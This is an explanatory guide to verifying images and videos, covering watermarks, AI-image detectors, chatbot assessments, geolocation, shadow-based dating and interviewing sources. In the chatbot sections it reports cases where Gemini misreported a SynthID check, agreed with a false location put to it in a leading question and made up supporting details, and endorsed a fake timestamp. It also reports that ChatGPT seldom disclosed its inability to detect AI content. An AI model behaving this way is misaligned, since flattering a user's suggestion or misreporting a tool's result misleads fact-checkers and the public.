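A watermark is embedded in an image's pixels, so it can survive processing that would delete a manifest. Google's SynthID makes changes to an image that people cannot see but a matching detector can read, and it also works on video and audio. In July 2026, a fabricated image of US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread across several platforms as screenshots, and the watermark was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

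SynthID watermarks used to be awkward to check because each company's tool read only its own. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced on 7 October that Google was opening a standalone detector to everyone. The detector covers watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

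A detected SynthID watermark is strong evidence that someone made or edited the image with a participating tool. Finding no watermark is only weak evidence about the image's origin, because the image may come from a generator that does not use SynthID, or someone may have damaged the watermark. OpenAI's checker looks for both C2PA data and SynthID. *Advancing content provenance*, from OpenAI, explains that the checker does not give a definitive conclusion when it finds neither, since people can sometimes strip these signals.

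A positive watermark result does not show how much of an image AI produced. One of the pictures in Caulfield's overnight run supposedly showed John F. Kennedy indoors while someone fastened his back brace. Caulfield added a SynthID check by hand, which took about thirty seconds. According to the resulting fact-check, the image "was made or edited with AI from a SynthID partner", but the check did not establish which part. AI might have produced the whole scene or only cleaned up an old photograph.

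The fact-check then dealt separately with the brace. The watermark had no bearing on whether Kennedy wore one or whether it caused his death, as the post claimed. An auction house had published pictures of the brace and a different photograph of Kennedy wearing one outdoors, so he did wear one. A published review of his medical records describes its role in his death as disputed.

Full Fact checked a crowd picture that people claimed showed a march in London on 16 May. *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reported a SynthID watermark, which indicated that Google's tools had made or edited the picture. It also established that the picture had been online since at least February, which is enough to disprove the claim without the watermark.

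Hits can also be wrong, or at least disputed. Two weeks after Google opened its detector, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The denials are not conclusive, because people can use an AI editing feature without realising it, but a single hit should not be the only evidence for a public accusation.

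### When a chatbot relays the result

A chatbot can also misreport a detector's result. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. According to The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026), reporters asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to check the picture for the SynthID watermark. Gemini first said the watermark was present, and the reporters published that. On a second attempt, it said the picture was authentic and did not mention SynthID. On a third, it said SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI. Google could not reproduce the first answer, and nobody outside the company could tell which was right. An earlier photograph of the same scene, posted by the homeland security secretary, was better evidence because it showed Levy Armstrong not crying.

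Six months later, Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found a more consistent fault. Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, uploaded real and AI-generated files to the same Gemini chats in different orders. Gemini repeated its result for the first file whenever he asked about the second. Google had fixed this by 16 July, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm the fix.

An agent also relays tool results, so the same thing could happen to it. The safest design is to call the detector directly and store its raw output next to the agent's summary. OpenAI's *Content provenance* documents a suitable interface, which returns separate results for C2PA and SynthID. In the sample response, an image has a trusted C2PA credential from OpenAI but no detected SynthID watermark, so a checker who looked only for the watermark would have missed the credential. The interface also omits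 any check that does not apply to the file, instead of returning "not detected". An agent's report should likewise distinguish checks that did not apply from checks that found nothing.

### AI-image detectors

Detectors have to work without a signal deliberately added to the image. Most are models trained on real and generated images that score each new image. If the score is above a threshold, often 50%, the tool labels the image AI-generated.

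AI-image detectors do much worse on images that circulate as news than on standard tests. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, most of them presented as photographs of events or people, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. They kept screenshots and compressed copies because those are what people see. Their October 2026 results cover ten dedicated image detectors, six language models specialised in forensics and eight general-purpose models. Average balanced accuracy was 58% for the dedicated detectors, 60% for the specialised models and 73% for the general-purpose models, compared with 50% for guessing.

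One detector that the researchers trained averaged 95% across eight earlier benchmarks but scored 61% on this one. The ten dedicated detectors caught an average of only 28% of the fakes. This benchmark is deliberately hard, since many of its fakes were convincing enough for somebody to investigate, so detectors would probably catch more of the ordinary AI pictures on social media.

Small edits were especially difficult to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited pictures, and most of the models accepted both versions as real in 17 of these pairs. In one pair, the edit removed two vehicles parked in front of a shop, and somebody had reportedly submitted the edited picture as proof of clearing a fire hazard. For this pair, none of the 24 models accepted the original and rejected the edit.

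Compression can also make real images look fake to a detector. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) measured how a detector's scores change when images are saved as WebP, a compressed format common on websites. In two versions of the detector, the scores of real images moved towards "fake" by 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations, while those of generated images hardly changed. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical real photograph saved as WebP would look more suspicious than about five-sixths of unconverted ones. A correction removed most of the shift, but it also lowered the scores of generated images by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, which makes fakes easier to miss.

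*TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on AI-generated images that contain a lot of text, such as fake documents and posters, and found that even the best detector was not robust to JPEG compression.

Commercial AI image detectors vary widely in accuracy. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the free or cheapest versions of five detectors on 15 published photographs from the Iran war. The tools wrongly flagged real photographs in 10 of 75 attempts, or 13.3% (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, May 2026). ScamAI flagged six of the 15, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine flagged none, but they also caught the fewest of the versions that NewsGuard had edited heavily with AI, with Sightengine catching five of 15.

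NewsGuard also made lightly edited versions, with better lighting and a blurred background. The tools flagged between 27% and 93% of these. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about whether such pictures should be flagged, because an AI filter has changed them without changing what they show. The scores for individual tools are rough because the test used only 15 photographs.

Even so, people treat detector scores as proof. In March 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café after false rumours that he was dead or maimed. Users on X shared a Hive result giving a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and claimed this proved his death. Other footage from the same café confirmed the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues suspect that a filter or light edit had blurred the background and caused the false positive.

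### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged image is fake depends on both the detector's accuracy and the share of fakes among the images it checks.

Take an invented example. A newsroom checks 1,000 images, of which 50 (5%) are fake. Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real images. It therefore flags 45 fakes, but it also flags 95 of the 950 real images. Of the 140 flagged images, 45 are fake:

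0.05 × 0.90 ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 ÷ 0.140 ≈ 32%

So about two out of three flagged images would be real, even though the detector sounds accurate. The absence of a flag is more informative here, since only five of the 860 unflagged images are fake.

The next table repeats the calculation with three real models from Yu and colleagues' test and adds a queue in which half the images are fake. B-Free is a dedicated detector, FakeVLM is a specialized forensic model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is a general-purpose model.

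| Detector | Fakes caught | Real photos flagged | Flagged images that are fake, if 5% of all images are | Flagged images that are fake, if 50% are | Unflagged images that are fake, if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 32% | 90% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 67% | 97% | 29% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 38% | 92% | 40% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 7% | 57% | 40% |

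When fakes are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. Gemini catches fewer fakes than the invented detector, but its flags are about twice as reliable because it seldom flags a real photograph. When fakes are common, a flag from Gemini is very strong evidence that a picture is fake, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that it is real. A fact-checker's queue of suspicious pictures is probably closer to the 50% columns than a random sample of posts would be, but nobody knows the true share of fakes on a given day.

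Reporters in Schellmann and colleagues' workshop complained, understandably, that they could not do much with a 70% confidence rating. They would prefer a plain yes or no, but that would hide the same uncertainty. They need the tool's error rate on similar pictures.

Running several detectors helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same images. In Yu and colleagues' test, at least three quarters of the models in each of the three groups missed the same 96 fakes. When the researchers paired a dedicated detector with a general-purpose model and counted an image as fake if either one flagged it, balanced accuracy improved over the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 pairings, because combining them also added false alarms.

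Detectors are better suited to jobs where individual mistakes matter little. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a system that checks millions of posts a day, adds up the results for each account, and shows fewer posts from some accounts that post a lot of AI material. One misjudged photograph has little effect on an account's total, but a fact-check usually depends on a single picture.

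### Chatbots as judges of images

People also ask chatbots whether something is AI-generated. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, January 2026) reports NewsGuard's test of Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, without giving the model versions. NewsGuard made 20 videos with OpenAI's generator Sora, removed the visible logo with a free tool, and asked each chatbot two questions about each video. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the logo left in, the failure rates fell to 30%, 7.5% and zero, which suggests that the chatbots relied mostly on the logo to identify the videos.

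OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of its answers. Gemini did better with images from Google's generator, identifying all five that NewsGuard tried as AI-generated even after their visible marks were removed. SynthID, the invisible watermark Google embeds in its generated images, would explain this result.

In February, Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims just before publishing its own checks. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, and recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about AI-generated pictures. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and still did so after Full Fact had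 published its check.

Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so these errors cannot be expressed as a rate. The companies also objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to posts instead of the image or video files, and Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its current website consistently debunked the same claims.

Yu and colleagues' October test is fairer in that respect, because every model received the image itself. It also suggests that newer models are better. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of real photographs, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught 40.5% and flagged 1.7%. The best general-purpose models are therefore more useful than any dedicated detector in the test, though they still miss a large share of fakes.

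The models sometimes identify fakes using background knowledge or surrounding material rather than by examining pixels. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it because the light and terrain looked right. On the 126 fakes that came with surrounding text or other material, cropping to the picture alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 62% to 34%. Some of the images, and articles debunking them, may also have been in the models' training data. The models would have none of this help with a new fake about an obscure event.

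An agent should therefore treat a chatbot's assessment of a picture as a lead to check. If the assessment includes the claim that the sign never burned, the agent can look for reports and photographs from that day and cite those.

### Wording the results

An agent can run all of these checks and report them, provided it doesn't draw conclusions from missing evidence. If a tool finds no watermark, the summary must not say the content is "not AI-generated". For each check, the report should attach the raw output and name the tool, the date and the copy examined, since a screenshot and an original file can give different results. The table gives invented examples.

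| Result | Wording the evidence supports | Conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| No EXIF data | "This copy, downloaded from X, has no EXIF data." | The sender removed it |
| EXIF data fits the story | "The EXIF time matches the sender's account. Anyone could have edited it." | The date is confirmed |
| Valid credential from a camera on the trust list | "The signature is valid, and the file has not changed since the camera signed it." | The caption is true |
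| No credential | "This copy contains no content credential." | The picture is suspect |
| SynthID detected | "Someone made or edited this image with an AI tool that uses SynthID. The result leaves open which part." | The event never happened |
| SynthID not detected | "Google's detector found no SynthID watermark in this copy on 5 December." | A camera took the picture |
| Check not run | "We did not check for a watermark, because the tool does not support this file type." | No watermark |
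| High detector score | "Detector A scored this copy at 97%. It wrongly flagged 3% of real news photographs in a recent test." | The picture is 97% likely to be fake |

The agent can use the same table to check a colleague's draft. For example, it can flag the term "AI-generated" if the tool found only that the picture was made or edited with AI.

When nothing else supports a detector score, an editor should decide whether to mention it. The agent should also ask a person before uploading a confidential source's file to an outside checker, because the manifest may contain the source's name.

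## Establishing where and when an image was taken

When a picture has no earlier copy online and no reliable metadata, investigators may still be able to work out where and when it was taken from what it shows. They call finding the place geolocation and finding the time chronolocation. Either can disprove a caption. If a caption says a video shows Beirut but the street in it is in Homs, the caption is false no matter who filmed the video.

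AI models have become much better at geolocation since 2025. In an October 2026 test, the best of them located just over half of a set of difficult photographs to within 25 km. That gives an investigator a good starting point, but the investigator still has to find the exact location.

### Finding the place

Investigators usually work from a large area down to a small one:

1. List the clues. Useful ones include writing, road markings, plants, roof shapes and the outline of hills. Clues fixed to the ground count for more than cars, clothes and boats, which travel.
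2. Narrow the region by asking where all of these clues occur together.
3. Look for candidate places within that region, using maps, place names and other people's photographs.
4. Compare each candidate with satellite images and street views, feature by feature.
5. Work out where the camera stood and which way it pointed.

Writing visible in an image can quickly narrow the search for where it was taken. One test image in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, 2026) shows a street in Copenhagen. A mural in Danish suggests the country, a shop sign reading "Nordic Abaya" gives a name to look up, and a bus stop display names the street, Nørrebrogade. The investigator then only has to compare the buildings along that street.

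Objects that line up in an image show where the camera was. If a minaret appears directly behind the left corner of a school, a straight line drawn on a map from the minaret through that corner and beyond it will pass through the camera's position. A second pair of aligned objects, such as a water tower behind the end of a wall, gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

Most of the necessary tools are free. Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts and abuses using public material and trains others to do so, lists Google Earth Pro, Street View and a search tool for OpenStreetMap in its *Online Open Source Investigation Toolkit*. The search tool can find places where particular features, such as a mosque and a railway bridge, are close together.

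Reference images can be false. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military facility near St Petersburg that somebody had hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake trees. Images from other providers still showed the buildings and paved areas. An investigator should therefore compare at least two providers before accepting or rejecting a match. They should also check the date of each image, because a missing building may be newer than the satellite picture.

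Coordinates also leave many questions open. In a 2025 remark quoted by Willison, Bellingcat's founder treats checking as part of the job, however quickly the location is found. In *OSINT Field Notes #14*, Strick (2026), an investigator who teaches these methods, gives an example of what a known location can leave unresolved. The example uses two videos of a street where someone was shot. One shows a person holding a gun, and the other shows a person on the ground. Strick matched the corners of the buildings to place both views on one sketch. The sketch also has an area that neither camera covered, where a different shooter could have stood the whole time.

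### Finding the time

Chronolocation often starts with things that change on a known date. If satellite images show that builders finished a tower between March and May, a picture of the tower under scaffolding dates from before the end of May. A shopfront or an advertisement can set a similar limit. With luck, one feature gives the earliest possible date and another the latest.

Weather records are more useful for ruling out a date than for confirming one. Fresh snow in an image contradicts a report of a warm, dry afternoon, but a sunny sky is consistent with many dates.

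Shadows can narrow the time an image was taken to minutes once the place and date are known. Bellingcat teaches the method in its *Introduction to Geolocation, Satellite Imagery Techniques & Chronolocation*, for uses such as proving the time of day of an airstrike.

Take a vertical pole 2 m high with a 3 m shadow on level ground. The pole and its shadow form two sides of a right-angled triangle, so the sun's height above the horizon, *h*, follows from their ratio:

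tan *h* = 2 ÷ 3, so *h* ≈ 34°

The sun reaches 34° at different times in different places, so the next step needs a location and a date. Suppose the pole is in Kut, a city in Iraq at 32.5° north, and the date is 15 October. On that day the sun is overhead at 8.6° south, a figure called its declination. The standard formula is:

sin *h* = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos *H*

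*H* is the angle the earth turns between that moment and solar noon, when the sun is highest. Solving for it gives cos *H* ≈ 0.76 and *H* ≈ 40°. The earth turns 15° an hour, so the picture was taken about 2 hours 40 minutes before or after solar noon. Solar noon in Kut that day is at 11:43 local time, so the time was about 9:00 or 14:25. The shadow points north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon, so its direction shows which time is correct.

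Small errors in measuring the shadow change the estimated time only modestly. If the shadow is between 2.8 and 3.2 m long, the morning time is between about 8:50 and 9:15. But shadows are difficult to measure in a photograph taken at an angle, and investigators often have to work out the length from objects whose distance apart they can measure on a map.

An error in the date matters more. On 21 December the sun in Kut barely reaches 34°, so the same shadow would mean the picture was taken within about half an hour of noon. In Oslo the sun never gets that high from October to mid-March, so a winter date there would be impossible. The method cannot identify a date by itself because the sun follows almost the same path on two days of the year. In Kut, its path on 15 October is close to its path in late February.

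An agent can do this calculation reliably by running a short program, or check it with SunCalc, a tool on Bellingcat's list that shows the sun's position for any place and time. The measurement and the assumptions that the ground is level and the pole is vertical need checking by hand.

### Bellingcat's tests

Bellingcat has tested chatbots on geolocation since 2023. In the remark that Willison quoted, its founder, Eliot Higgins, reported that they had improved dramatically by April 2025. He compared the change to "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric whisk".

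In June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests using 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports a second round that August, which used 20 of the photographs and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode came first in that round, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high.

One of the photographs showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Most of the older models chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort, where the Ferris wheel stands on a pier. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking chose a beach in France.

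In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* reported that leading models were "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Anthropic had given models 6,000 photographs from Flickr, without search or other tools. Mythos Preview, its best model on this test, had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km of their true location.

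For comparison, the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing locations from Google Street View, had a median error of 151 km. But the players saw different pictures and could move around in the scene. They are also the wrong comparison for verification work, because an investigator can search for hours and compare satellite images before answering.

Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, reported Bellingcat's own test that October. They used 52 photographs that had never appeared online, so no model could find or remember a published copy. They chose harder pictures than before and asked for a single set of coordinates. The models came from the Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT, Mistral and Kimi families. The test also included GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and GeoClip, a specialised model that predicts a location without generating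 text.

Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs (19%) within 1 km of where they were taken, and the top models placed more than half within 25 km. Postma and Ramalho concluded that the models had improved markedly and could narrow down a location faster than a person under specific conditions. None was close to perfect at finding the exact spot.

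The models seldom declined to answer. GeoSeer's fast version refused four photographs, Mistral Large 4 refused one, Kimi K2.6 failed to give coordinates once, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one picture. The instructions asked for coordinates, so this is not a fair test of abstention. Even so, with so few refusals, users can infer very little from a precise-looking answer about whether the model recognized the place.

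Bellingcat is also developing skills and tools for general-purpose agents. It calls the preliminary results promising but doesn't say how large the improvement is. Di Gisi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of Street View images in which agents with external tools made errors about 30% smaller. The models in that benchmark started with median errors of a few hundred kilometres, so a reduction of that size would not have brought a typical guess to the right street.

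### How to score a guess

Bellingcat scored the answers in two ways, because a model can be good at finding the right region and bad at finding the right street. One measure was the GeoGuessr score, which researchers at Stanford worked out from the game. *AI Geolocation Benchmark* gives the formula, with *d* as the error in kilometres:

score = 5,000 × e^(−*d* ÷ 1,492.7)

The score falls to about 37% of the maximum only when the error reaches 1,492.7 km, so an error of a few kilometres barely changes it. An error of 500 m earns 4,998 points and an error of 5 km earns 4,983, a difference of 0.3% of the maximum.

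A circle with a radius of 500 m covers about 0.8 square kilometres, and one with a radius of 5 km covers about 79, so an investigator has a hundred times as much ground to search with the larger circle.

Bellingcat's other measure, the Mean Log Score, runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal credit for each tenfold reduction in error. Cutting the error from 5 km to 500 m raises the score as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. The last column of the table illustrates such a scale, using invented end points of 100 for an error of 10 m and 0 for an error of 10,000 km.

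| Error | GeoGuessr score (out of 5,000) | Example of a logarithmic score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 | 72 |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 55 |
| 50 km | 4,835 | 38 |
| 500 km | 3,577 | 22 |
| 5,000 km | 175 | 5 |

Which geolocation tool performs best can depend on the measure used. In November 2026, fact-checkers at The Paper, a Chinese news site, tested six tools on ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that GeoSeer had the highest GeoGuessr score, followed by the Chinese chatbot Doubao. But the median error was only 0.39 km for the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, and 0.63 km for Geo-Sleuth, an open-source geolocation agent. Both placed six of the ten photographs within 1 km.

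GeoSeer and Doubao were less precise than ChatGPT on most pictures but more consistent, which the GeoGuessr score rewards. Someone who needs the exact street would probably prefer ChatGPT, whose median error was 0.39 km, although three of its ten answers were more than 25 km off. The paper reports only one run of each test and warns that chance may have affected the results.

### How models search for a place

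The Paper also compared how the tools reached their answers. Given a photograph of the coast in southern Chile, ChatGPT searched for a jetty it had picked out in the image and found a 2023 Chilean government decree that mentioned a jetty, a promenade and boathouses at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini reasoned from the landscape, starting with the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, moist wind crosses mountains.

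Human checkers use both approaches. Searching works well when the picture contains something man-made and distinctive. It can mislead in a landscape with few such clues, because an agent that starts with the wrong candidate can easily keep collecting material that supports it.

Inferring a location from the landscape can also go wrong. Di Gisi and colleagues tested nine models on 100 private photographs, mostly from Europe. The best result for naming the exact place was 66%, although Gemini 3 Pro named the right country in up to 95% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave two wrong answers for a photograph of the harbour at Marzamemi, in Sicily, when tested with two different sets of instructions. One answer was Tyre in Lebanon, based partly on the palm trees, the arched building and the warm evening light. The other was Crete, based partly on a red building on an islet that it mistook for a Greek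 chapel and a boat registration that it misread.

The same model did better at identifying a Milan park from an image when it used more of the park's fixed features. With one set of instructions, it used a hooded crow and the lampposts and named the wrong park. With the other, it also used the shape of the pond and the fencing, and correctly named Parco Sempione.

Photographs that people find easy to locate may not be easy for a model. The Paper's checkers rated a photograph of a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles as the easiest of their ten, because it showed a landmark and a clear bus-stop sign. It ranked seventh in the tools' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. A newsroom therefore also needs to check the tools' answers for locations that its own staff find easy.

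More elaborate tools do not guarantee better answers. Geo-Sleuth extracts text and metadata, runs a reverse image search, and compares the picture with satellite images and street views before a language model examines the leading candidates, yet it was slightly less accurate than ChatGPT in this small test. The Paper suspects that Geo-Sleuth's dependence on map imagery is a handicap with natural scenery. By ChatGPT's own account after the test, it had never used Google Earth's three-dimensional terrain to match a picture.

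### When the clues are false

Bellingcat, The Paper and Anthropic all used genuine photographs and asked for a location without suggesting one. In late 2025, WITNESS instead tried fakes, edited pictures and misleading questions, and described the results in a piece for the Reuters Institute.

One test used an AI-generated video labelled as CCTV from the Gaza border. ChatGPT did not recognise that the scene was artificial, and suggested two real border crossings, Erez and Kerem Shalom, as possible locations. ChatGPT and Gemini also accepted a generated picture of Times Square as genuine, citing the Coca-Cola billboard and the staircase at the TKTS ticket booth. They described the place correctly, but those details could not show whether a camera had taken the picture.

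Small edits misled the models too. WITNESS took a news photograph of a flood rescue in Spain, added an Arabic street sign and military uniforms, and removed the words "Guardia Civil" from a jacket. Gemini confidently identified the scene as a rescue after the 2023 earthquake in Morocco. ChatGPT's answer was more cautious about the country, but it relied largely on the sign and offered to look for reports and photographs of flood rescues in Arabic-speaking countries, a search that would have excluded Spain.

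A false timestamp was just as effective. A shopping centre in Kut burned down in July 2025. WITNESS edited a photograph of the ruin to make the building look intact and added a CCTV timestamp of 10:45 on 15 October 2025. WITNESS asked Gemini when the picture was taken, and its response described the shadows and street activity as consistent with the timestamp. Gemini's responses mentioned the fire only when WITNESS asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now.

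The fire was the decisive evidence, because it meant the building could not have been intact in October. Matching shadows would not have settled the question. A 2 m pole in Kut would cast a shadow of about 1.9 m at 10:45 that day, but a forger could start from a photograph with shadows of the right length.

The most worrying result came from an unedited photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv. Gemini identified it correctly when WITNESS asked a neutral question. WITNESS then told Gemini it had read that the picture came from the Los Angeles fires, and asked it to confirm this. Gemini's reply confirmed the false location and included made-up details to support it. Fact-checkers usually receive a picture with a caption, so an agent that reads the caption first could be misled in much the same way.

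Some of these findings are out of date because newer models perform better. GPT-5's poor results from August 2025 are little guide to the performance of GPT-6, which located most of The Paper's photographs to within a kilometre. In November 2026, Strick gave current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a photograph of a coffee window in Kyiv. When he searched Google Maps for the name on the sign, it led him to another branch, but all three chatbots identified the right street. WITNESS also got better answers from models about one of its Gaza pictures when it repeated the test later.

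An agent can also catch some of the fakes before trying to locate them. Google's image generator made the Times Square picture, so the detector that Google opened in October 2026 might find a SynthID watermark in it. The Gaza video came from Runway, which the detector did not cover at launch.

The newer tests do not show whether current models still accept a false timestamp or agree with a leading question. Software can easily reduce the second risk by giving a model the image without its caption, storing the answer, and only then comparing it with the caption. The software should also treat any date or place name visible in the image as a claim to check.

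### The Borhan Street video

Even a perfect location match does not prove that footage is authentic. Fact-checkers and AI-detection specialists disagreed, for example, about a video from Tajirish, in Tehran, that Iranian state media circulated on 15 June 2025 as a recording of a CCTV screen. It appeared to show the aftermath of an Israeli strike on a six-storey apartment building on Borhan Street. The fact-checkers matched the buildings and compared the video with other verified footage, and one investigator worked out the precise coordinates of two strikes.

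The specialists noticed that parts of the frame were blurred, possibly because someone had filled them in with AI, and that the blast seemed to move the motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. WITNESS calls the case unsolved.

Both groups could be right about what they saw. Geolocation tests the fixed background, which someone can leave unchanged while altering an explosion in real footage. A forger could also start with an ordinary photograph of the right street. The match therefore supports the claim that the location is Borhan Street, but it doesn't establish whether the camera recorded the explosion as it appears.

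WITNESS expects this problem to grow. In late 2025, video generators still struggled to reproduce the details of a real location consistently, which gave investigators a chance to spot errors, but WITNESS thought this limitation was unlikely to last. It also cited a video that Israel released of its strike on Evin Prison in Tehran as an example of fabricated footage of a real event, and said that major newsrooms had validated the footage.

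### Candidates from agents, the final match from people

Agents are most useful for producing candidate locations. They can read signs in many languages, recognise plants and building styles from places a newsroom has never covered, and do the tedious work of checking hundreds of street views. An agent should report several candidates, including those it rejected, and link to the map or street view behind each. Geo-Sleuth's reports already include coordinates, an estimated margin of error, supporting images and a confidence rating.

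A person should then make the final match by checking each fixed feature in the picture against the map. If the candidate location is right, this often takes only a few minutes. Checking the map is better than relying on the agent's explanation, because *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) found that models can be good at locating photographs and still very bad at explaining which clues they used. Postma and Ramalho also think people remain necessary, since Bellingcat's reputation depends on pinpoint accuracy and the best models still get some locations wrong.

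An agent can check a colleague's proposed location by looking for other places with the same features, or by recalculating the sun's position for the claimed time. If it finds a second street that fits equally well, the colleague needs to find a feature that distinguishes the two before publishing. For a picture with almost no clues, like the one of a road beside Lake Turkana in Kenya that The Paper's checkers rated hardest, the agent should give the likely region and pass the case to someone who knows the area.

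## Contacting sources and witnesses

The original file of a video is usually on somebody's phone, and only the people who were there know what happened outside the frame. A checker who has searched for older copies and matched the location often still has to ask the person who filmed it. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) warns that some videos may be nearly impossible to verify without the original file from the source.

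AI agents can do most of the preparation for a conversation with a source or witness. They can also send messages, but a person should usually decide whether to send them, because a message can put its recipient in danger and nobody can reliably take it back.

### What the source can supply

A checker first needs to know whether the person who shared an item also made it. In *Verifying User-Generated Content*, a chapter of the *Verification Handbook*, Wardle describes a man who posted a photograph supposedly showing Typhoon Usagi heading towards Hong Kong. His wife had emailed it to him, and it was an old picture of another event. He had made an honest mistake, and a reporter who asked where he got the photograph would soon have learned that he hadn't taken it. Wardle adds that people often admit they did not film footage themselves when asked directly.

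The original file may include metadata that a platform removed, and it may be sharper or longer than the posted copy. Many messaging apps compress pictures and strip their metadata, so the reporter should ask for the original as a file attachment or through an upload link.

Other pictures from the same few minutes are nearly as useful. In *Verification*, Bell recommends asking whether the person has photos or videos they haven't uploaded. Someone who copied a clip from another account usually has nothing more to send.

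Eyewitnesses can also describe what the camera missed, although Bell warns that they may not know what they witnessed. He therefore checks the source and the content separately, and sets aside everything the source said when he checks the content. For example, the video "Syria Hero Boy" seemed to show children under sniper fire, but Norwegian filmmakers shot it in Malta and intended people to take it as real. They could have supplied the original file and the unused takes even though the scene was staged.

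Finally, a newsroom needs permission to use the material. Bell also treats the request as a test, because people who don't have the right to give permission get "pretty jumpy" when someone asks formally. The test can miss honest mistakes. In First Draft's example of a video filmed in Cairo and posted by a friend in Paris, the friend might readily give permission, not realizing that only the person in Cairo has the right to.

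### Questions to ask

Wardle's key questions are where the person was standing, what they could see and what camera they used. The table lists the other usual questions.

| Question | How to test the answer |
|---|---|
| Did you film this yourself? | Search for older copies, and see whether the account usually posts its own material |
| Where were you standing, and which way were you facing? | Mark the spot on a map and check that the same buildings line up as in the video |
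| When did you start filming? | Compare the file's creation time, the shadows and the time of the first post |
| What did you film it with? | Compare the answer with the camera model and resolution in the original file |
| What happened just before and after? | Ask for the other clips, and check that weather, clothing and vehicles agree |
| Can you send the original file? | Compare it with the posted copy, frame by frame |
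| What did you see yourself, and what did others tell you? | Compare the first part with the picture and sound, and look for another witness for the rest |
| May we use it, and should we name you? | The file cannot settle who owns the rights, but hesitation is a reason to ask more |

Open questions work best. If a reporter asks, "Were you on the hotel roof?", an impostor only has to say yes. "Where were you?" makes the person supply a detail that the reporter can check.

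Fact-checkers need to convert times to the same time zone before comparing them. Video files normally store their creation time in UTC, the international reference time, so a clip filmed in Paris at 17:45 in July should show 15:45. Browne, in *Verifying Video*, another chapter of the handbook, describes a case in which officials overlooked this kind of difference. After the chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, people uploaded videos in the early hours of 21 August 2013, but YouTube dated them 20 August because it used California time. Russia's foreign ministry and others claimed that the videos had been staged and uploaded before the attack.

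### Storyful's early practice

Malachy Browne, who later co-founded the New York Times visual investigations team, learned this work at Storyful, a company in Dublin. He told the Reuters Institute that Storyful began watching social media for newsworthy events in late 2010 and early 2011. Large amounts of video were soon coming out of Libya, Tunisia, Egypt, Yemen and Syria, and traditional newsrooms did not know how far to trust it. Storyful checked the footage. It later also managed the rights for the footage's owners and earned them money by licensing it to news organisations.

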